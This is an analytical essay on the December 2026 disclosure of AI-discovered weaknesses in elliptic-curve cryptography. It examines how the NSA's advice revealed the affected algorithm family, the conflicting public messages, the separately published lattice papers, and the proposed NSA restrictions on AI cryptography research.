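| 2 December | The White House cyber office, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA told the public | The discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" | Which cryptography was affected |
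| 2 December | Eight technology companies told organizations everywhere | They should adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible" | What the discoveries were |
| 3 December | NIST told users of its standards | It was still confident in the post-quantum standards and would retire older ones sooner | Which older standards were affected |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the press | The discovery was new and valid, and not an immediate threat | Which algorithms it concerned |
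| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI told the public | Each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, and the post-quantum standards were unaffected | The algorithms, the methods and the exact timelines |

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) lists the eight companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Cloudflare's chief executive said the company had received a briefing, so at least one company that had not made the discovery knew more than the public did. The NSA also briefed the British agency.

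In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". However, VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. A finder that consults a government should have its own public explanation ready from the first day, since the government may issue a warning before the agreed date or before any date has been agreed.

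### How the advice revealed the family

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the programming language Go, worked out a likely answer on the day of the warning, without inside information. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he compared the agency's new advice with its standing rules.

The NSA keeps two lists of algorithms for classified systems. The older one dates from 2015 and allows RSA with long keys and the larger elliptic curves. The newer one allows only post-quantum methods for general use. Against that background, three pieces of the new advice stood out:

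1. Operators should look particularly for methods on neither list. The NSA's examples included elliptic curves smaller than the approved ones, which covers the 256-bit curves that much of the internet uses.
2. Where operators could not yet install post-quantum methods, they could use RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger curve P-384 for the time being. Some old equipment could stay on 2,048-bit RSA.
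3. Operators could use a hybrid, which combines an old method with a post-quantum one. The NSA had previously advised against hybrids, so Valsorda took the change as a sign of haste, because this hybrid was the quickest thing to install.

Valsorda then reasoned by elimination. An agency that knew RSA or the larger curves were unsafe would be unlikely to recommend them, even as a stopgap, and it was urging everyone to adopt lattice methods. That left the 256-bit curves, which he concluded were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers, because the news had come from AI companies and nobody had announced the advance in quantum hardware that a quantum attack would need.

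The NSA's removal list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not say anyone had broken the algorithms on the list, none of which it approved for national security systems anyway. The smaller curves would have been on a list of unapproved methods whatever the companies had found. Readers could infer more from the recommended stopgaps, which implied that the alternatives were unaffected. Picking out one of four candidates (lattices, RSA, large curves and small curves) takes two yes-or-no answers, and the advice supplied roughly that much information.

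The guess about the affected family seems to have been right. On 8 December, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the models had found a weakness in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography that could be exploited without a quantum computer. Kaminsky's DNS flaw had stayed secret for 13 days after he announced that it existed, but here people were openly discussing the affected family within hours, although the method had not come out.

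Attackers now know that there is something to find and where to point a capable model. Gidney thought this kind of knowledge could make a withheld solution much easier to reproduce. Attackers still have to do the mathematics, and they may need a great deal of computing power to use the result.

The NSA could not easily have avoided the leak. Advice to move to post-quantum methods would have revealed very little on its own, because it is the right response to a flaw in either RSA or elliptic curves. The stopgaps revealed which family had the flaw, but some operators needed them. Without them, an operator who could not yet install post-quantum methods might have switched from a sound method to a weak one. The agency could have sent the stopgaps to operators privately, but it would also have had to send them to the contractors who supply the operators' networks.

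Larkmoor's ministry could at least learn how much its advice reveals before publishing it, by showing the draft to an expert who knows nothing about the finding and asking what they can infer from it. If a ministry told hospitals to stock one particular drug, for example, a pharmacologist could probably narrow down the threat as quickly as Valsorda did.

### Conflicting guesses about RSA

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave different advice the same day. In a post on X that Tsai reproduces, he wrote that the matter was a big deal, that he could not yet give all the details, and that people should assume the problem affected "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

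Valsorda thought RSA might be fine for a while. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, presented the two readings together on 3 December, and an engineer would have had trouble choosing between them. Valsorda had shown his reasoning but had seen no secret material, and Prince, who had received a briefing, could not show his. Prince may simply have been giving cautious advice, because everyone will have to replace both methods eventually, but readers who knew about the briefing could easily have taken his advice as a hint that RSA had been broken too.

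*Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites a later Financial Times report for the claim that the discovery "does not affect RSA". This offers some reassurance, but so brief a summary could mean either that RSA is as strong as before or only that nobody has broken it, and a method can become weaker without being broken.

The word "broken" also caused confusion. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken, and added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. To a cryptographer, a method is broken if an attack beats its intended level of security, even if nobody could afford to carry out the attack. Most readers would take it to mean that criminals can read their messages. The agencies could have prevented much of this confusion by giving a rough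 cost for an attack, without revealing the method. VandeHei's unnamed sources came closer to giving such an estimate than any official.

### An urgent warning and a calm one

The NSA told operators to "immediately accelerate" their switch. On the same day, in a joint statement with the White House cyber office and CISA, it said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if an attack was barely practical, as Valsorda suggested it might be, and only a few rich organizations could use it for now. Such an attack would be urgent for a military network whose secrets must last for decades, but a distant concern for somebody shopping online. The agencies did not explain this difference to the public, who read both messages.

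Anthropic's lattice papers had come out two days earlier and added to the confusion. Matishak and Martin could not tell at first whether the agencies meant those papers. They noted that the NSA had mentioned several companies and had left its lattice recommendations unchanged, which both suggested a separate finding. On 5 December, three days later, the companies confirmed that the papers were unrelated to the warning.

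By then people had filled in the missing details themselves. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a "messy and confusing disclosure process" and an information vacuum. He lists rumours, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. Reporters could also unintentionally make the warning sound stronger. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, opened by reporting a government warning that AI models were "getting closer to cracking the encryption that underpins all of modern life", whereas the agencies had said that discoveries affected some of the cryptography in use.

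Bitcoin fell to a two-year low by 3 December, according to the headline of Constantin's article, and Reuters attributed a dramatic fall in its price to the warning. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose. It is hard to say how much of Bitcoin's fall was panic. Elliptic curves protect its owners' wallets, so a weakness in them is a sound reason to value it less, and the price also fell during a week of rumours about other mathematical breakthroughs. But investors had to trade on guesses about a fact that several companies and at least two governments already knew, and anyone who had been briefed could have profited from it.

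On 5 December the government and the companies tried to calm people with coordinated statements, which were meant to avoid repeating the week's "chaotic rollout" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). An American official said that nobody needed to hoard food. The companies said who had made the discovery, whether it concerned the lattice papers, and whether the replacement standards shared the weakness, all of which the agencies had left unclear. None of these answers would have helped an attacker much, and the agencies could probably have given all three on 2 December.

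### What defenders gained

Despite the confusion, organizations heard about the weakness while they could still prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned and about three years before the first federal deadline, with critical systems done sooner. Reuters reported that Google and Mozilla also sped up their plans after the announcement. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring older standards. These are only promises so far, and companies could miss their dates. Still, getting large software makers to move their plans up by several years is a substantial result for a warning that contained no technical finding.

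The finding also gained credibility without being published. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the British cybersecurity agency, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". His agency is much better placed than a newspaper to judge such a claim, but it had learned of the discovery from the NSA, and Whitehouse did not say whether his staff had checked the mathematics.

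The two companies' separate discoveries are further evidence that the weakness is real. They also make the secret less likely to last, because both companies found the weakness in recent months with similar models, and a third could well do the same.

The warning also did harm that will take longer to appear. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, compares the likely scramble to the Y2K repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. Hurried changes can take important systems down. An organization that knows it uses only large curves or long RSA keys could move more carefully, but no official source has said which algorithms are affected, so it has to rely on a blog post to decide.

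### The lattice papers

Anthropic handled its other discovery differently. One of its models had found results about lattice cryptography, including a new theoretical attack for quantum computers. The company showed them to the US government and to a group of outside experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. On 30 November it published the papers for anyone to check. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

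Specialists were able to assess the threat almost immediately. Outside cryptographers judged the research interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, according to Soghoian, and Caputo and colleagues report that independent experts considered the attack impractical. By 3 December NIST had assessed the work and said it remained confident. Valsorda took some comfort from the papers, reasoning that the companies had evidently examined lattices and this was the best attack they had found.

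Publication did not prevent all misunderstanding. Matishak and Martin report a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that the necessary quantum computers were years away. Many readers later mixed up the lattice results with the secret ones. But readers could judge how serious the published attack was by reading the mathematics or an assessment by people who had read it, while they could only compare hints about the unpublished finding.

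The lattice attack was safer to publish than the weakness in current cryptography. The attack requires a large quantum computer that nobody has built yet, so publishing it gave defenders years to prepare before anyone could use it. The weakness in current cryptography may need only ordinary computers. Publishing it in full on 30 November would have exposed systems that their owners could not replace for months or years.

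The companies could have had a similar group of cryptographers review the secret results without publishing them. The reviewers would have agreed to state publicly whether the finding was correct, roughly how expensive an attack would be, and whether the withheld parts would change a reader's view of the danger. This is close to SecureBio's rule for its own redacted reports. Whitehouse addressed the first point, but no named expert addressed the other two.

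### Who was allowed to explain

Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, argues that the wrong people communicated the warning. NIST is responsible for the civilian cryptography standards, but its only statement appeared late on 3 December and was not linked from its home page. NIST staff mentioned standards vulnerable to quantum computers but did not say which of them, if any, the new discovery affected. They expressed confidence about the lattice research, but apparently not about the private reports. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it also breaks codes.

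It is unclear how much NIST knew. CAISI, which heard from the companies early on, was set up within NIST, so some people at NIST may have known more than the agency published. If so, someone at NIST or elsewhere decided that the agency should stay silent.

Soghoian also says, qualified by "as I understand it", that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to information about the most important event of their careers if they speak. Academic cryptographers have largely said nothing. Soghoian proposes briefing cryptographers and letting them talk, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. A complete release from secrecy would defeat the purpose of the second stage, but an agreement could list in advance what a briefed expert may say and allow the expert to correct a false rumour. Prince, for example, could then have said plainly whether his remark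 about RSA was a fact or a precaution.

People also want to know whether the NSA already knew of the weakness, which the companies said had "always existed". Wang speculates that the agency had known since at least 2015, when it dropped P-256 from its approved list, and kept quiet so it could spy. That would fit the dates, but the agency may have had other reasons to prefer a larger curve. Whitehouse's use of the word "new" is slight evidence against the theory, although he may not know what the NSA knew. As Soghoian says, only people with access to classified information could settle the question. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists to weigh whether to disclose such weaknesses, but its published totals would not reveal a decision about this one.

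The companies defended their silence in the joint statement. They said they test whether models can break cryptography because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and people come to trust a cipher when it survives attempts to break it. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They were also adding safeguards to stop customers and the companies' internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

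These are good reasons for withholding the methods but weaker ones for withholding the dates. An exact timeline might help a rival estimate how much work the discovery took, but the month the government received the report would reveal very little about that. Knowing the month would let the public judge whether the companies reported "promptly", as they said, and how long the government waited before warning anyone. According to Reuters, Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request by October, which suggests that the agency knew of a problem at least a month before it spoke publicly.

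### The reported pause and the "first look"

The disclosures also led to a dispute over whether the research should continue. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had almost stopped in November. VandeHei also reported a request to pause but could not establish whether every company had complied.

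The same sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering three rules. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would limit paying users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

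The proposals respond to a real danger, as American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. Limiting how many people work on a secret result reduces the risk of theft, and not producing the result avoids it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

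Many others think the restrictions would backfire. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026), Geller reports that industry leaders and independent experts expect controls on research to harm national security. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results if the government classified them. Anthropic's foreign employees were in a similar position in June, when the government barred them from the company's models.

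A pause also stops defensive work. The NSA has told some operators to rely on the larger curves and RSA in the meantime, but researchers cannot find out whether those methods share the weakness without studying it. If the agency wants less research on attacks, it could still allow a small group to test the stopgaps.

Giving the NSA the first look would change two-stage disclosure more than the other proposals. The NSA would receive every significant finding before NIST and the companies that have to replace the affected software. It has the skill to judge such findings, and VandeHei argues that no other federal body could. But it could also use them, so its interest in an early warning would sometimes conflict with everyone else's. A short deadline would reduce this problem. For example, NIST and the main software makers could automatically receive each finding 14 days after the NSA does.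 Reuters mentions no such limit among the proposals.

The agency replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes a longer excerpt, in which the agency added that the collaboration let American companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency had not said whether it asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.
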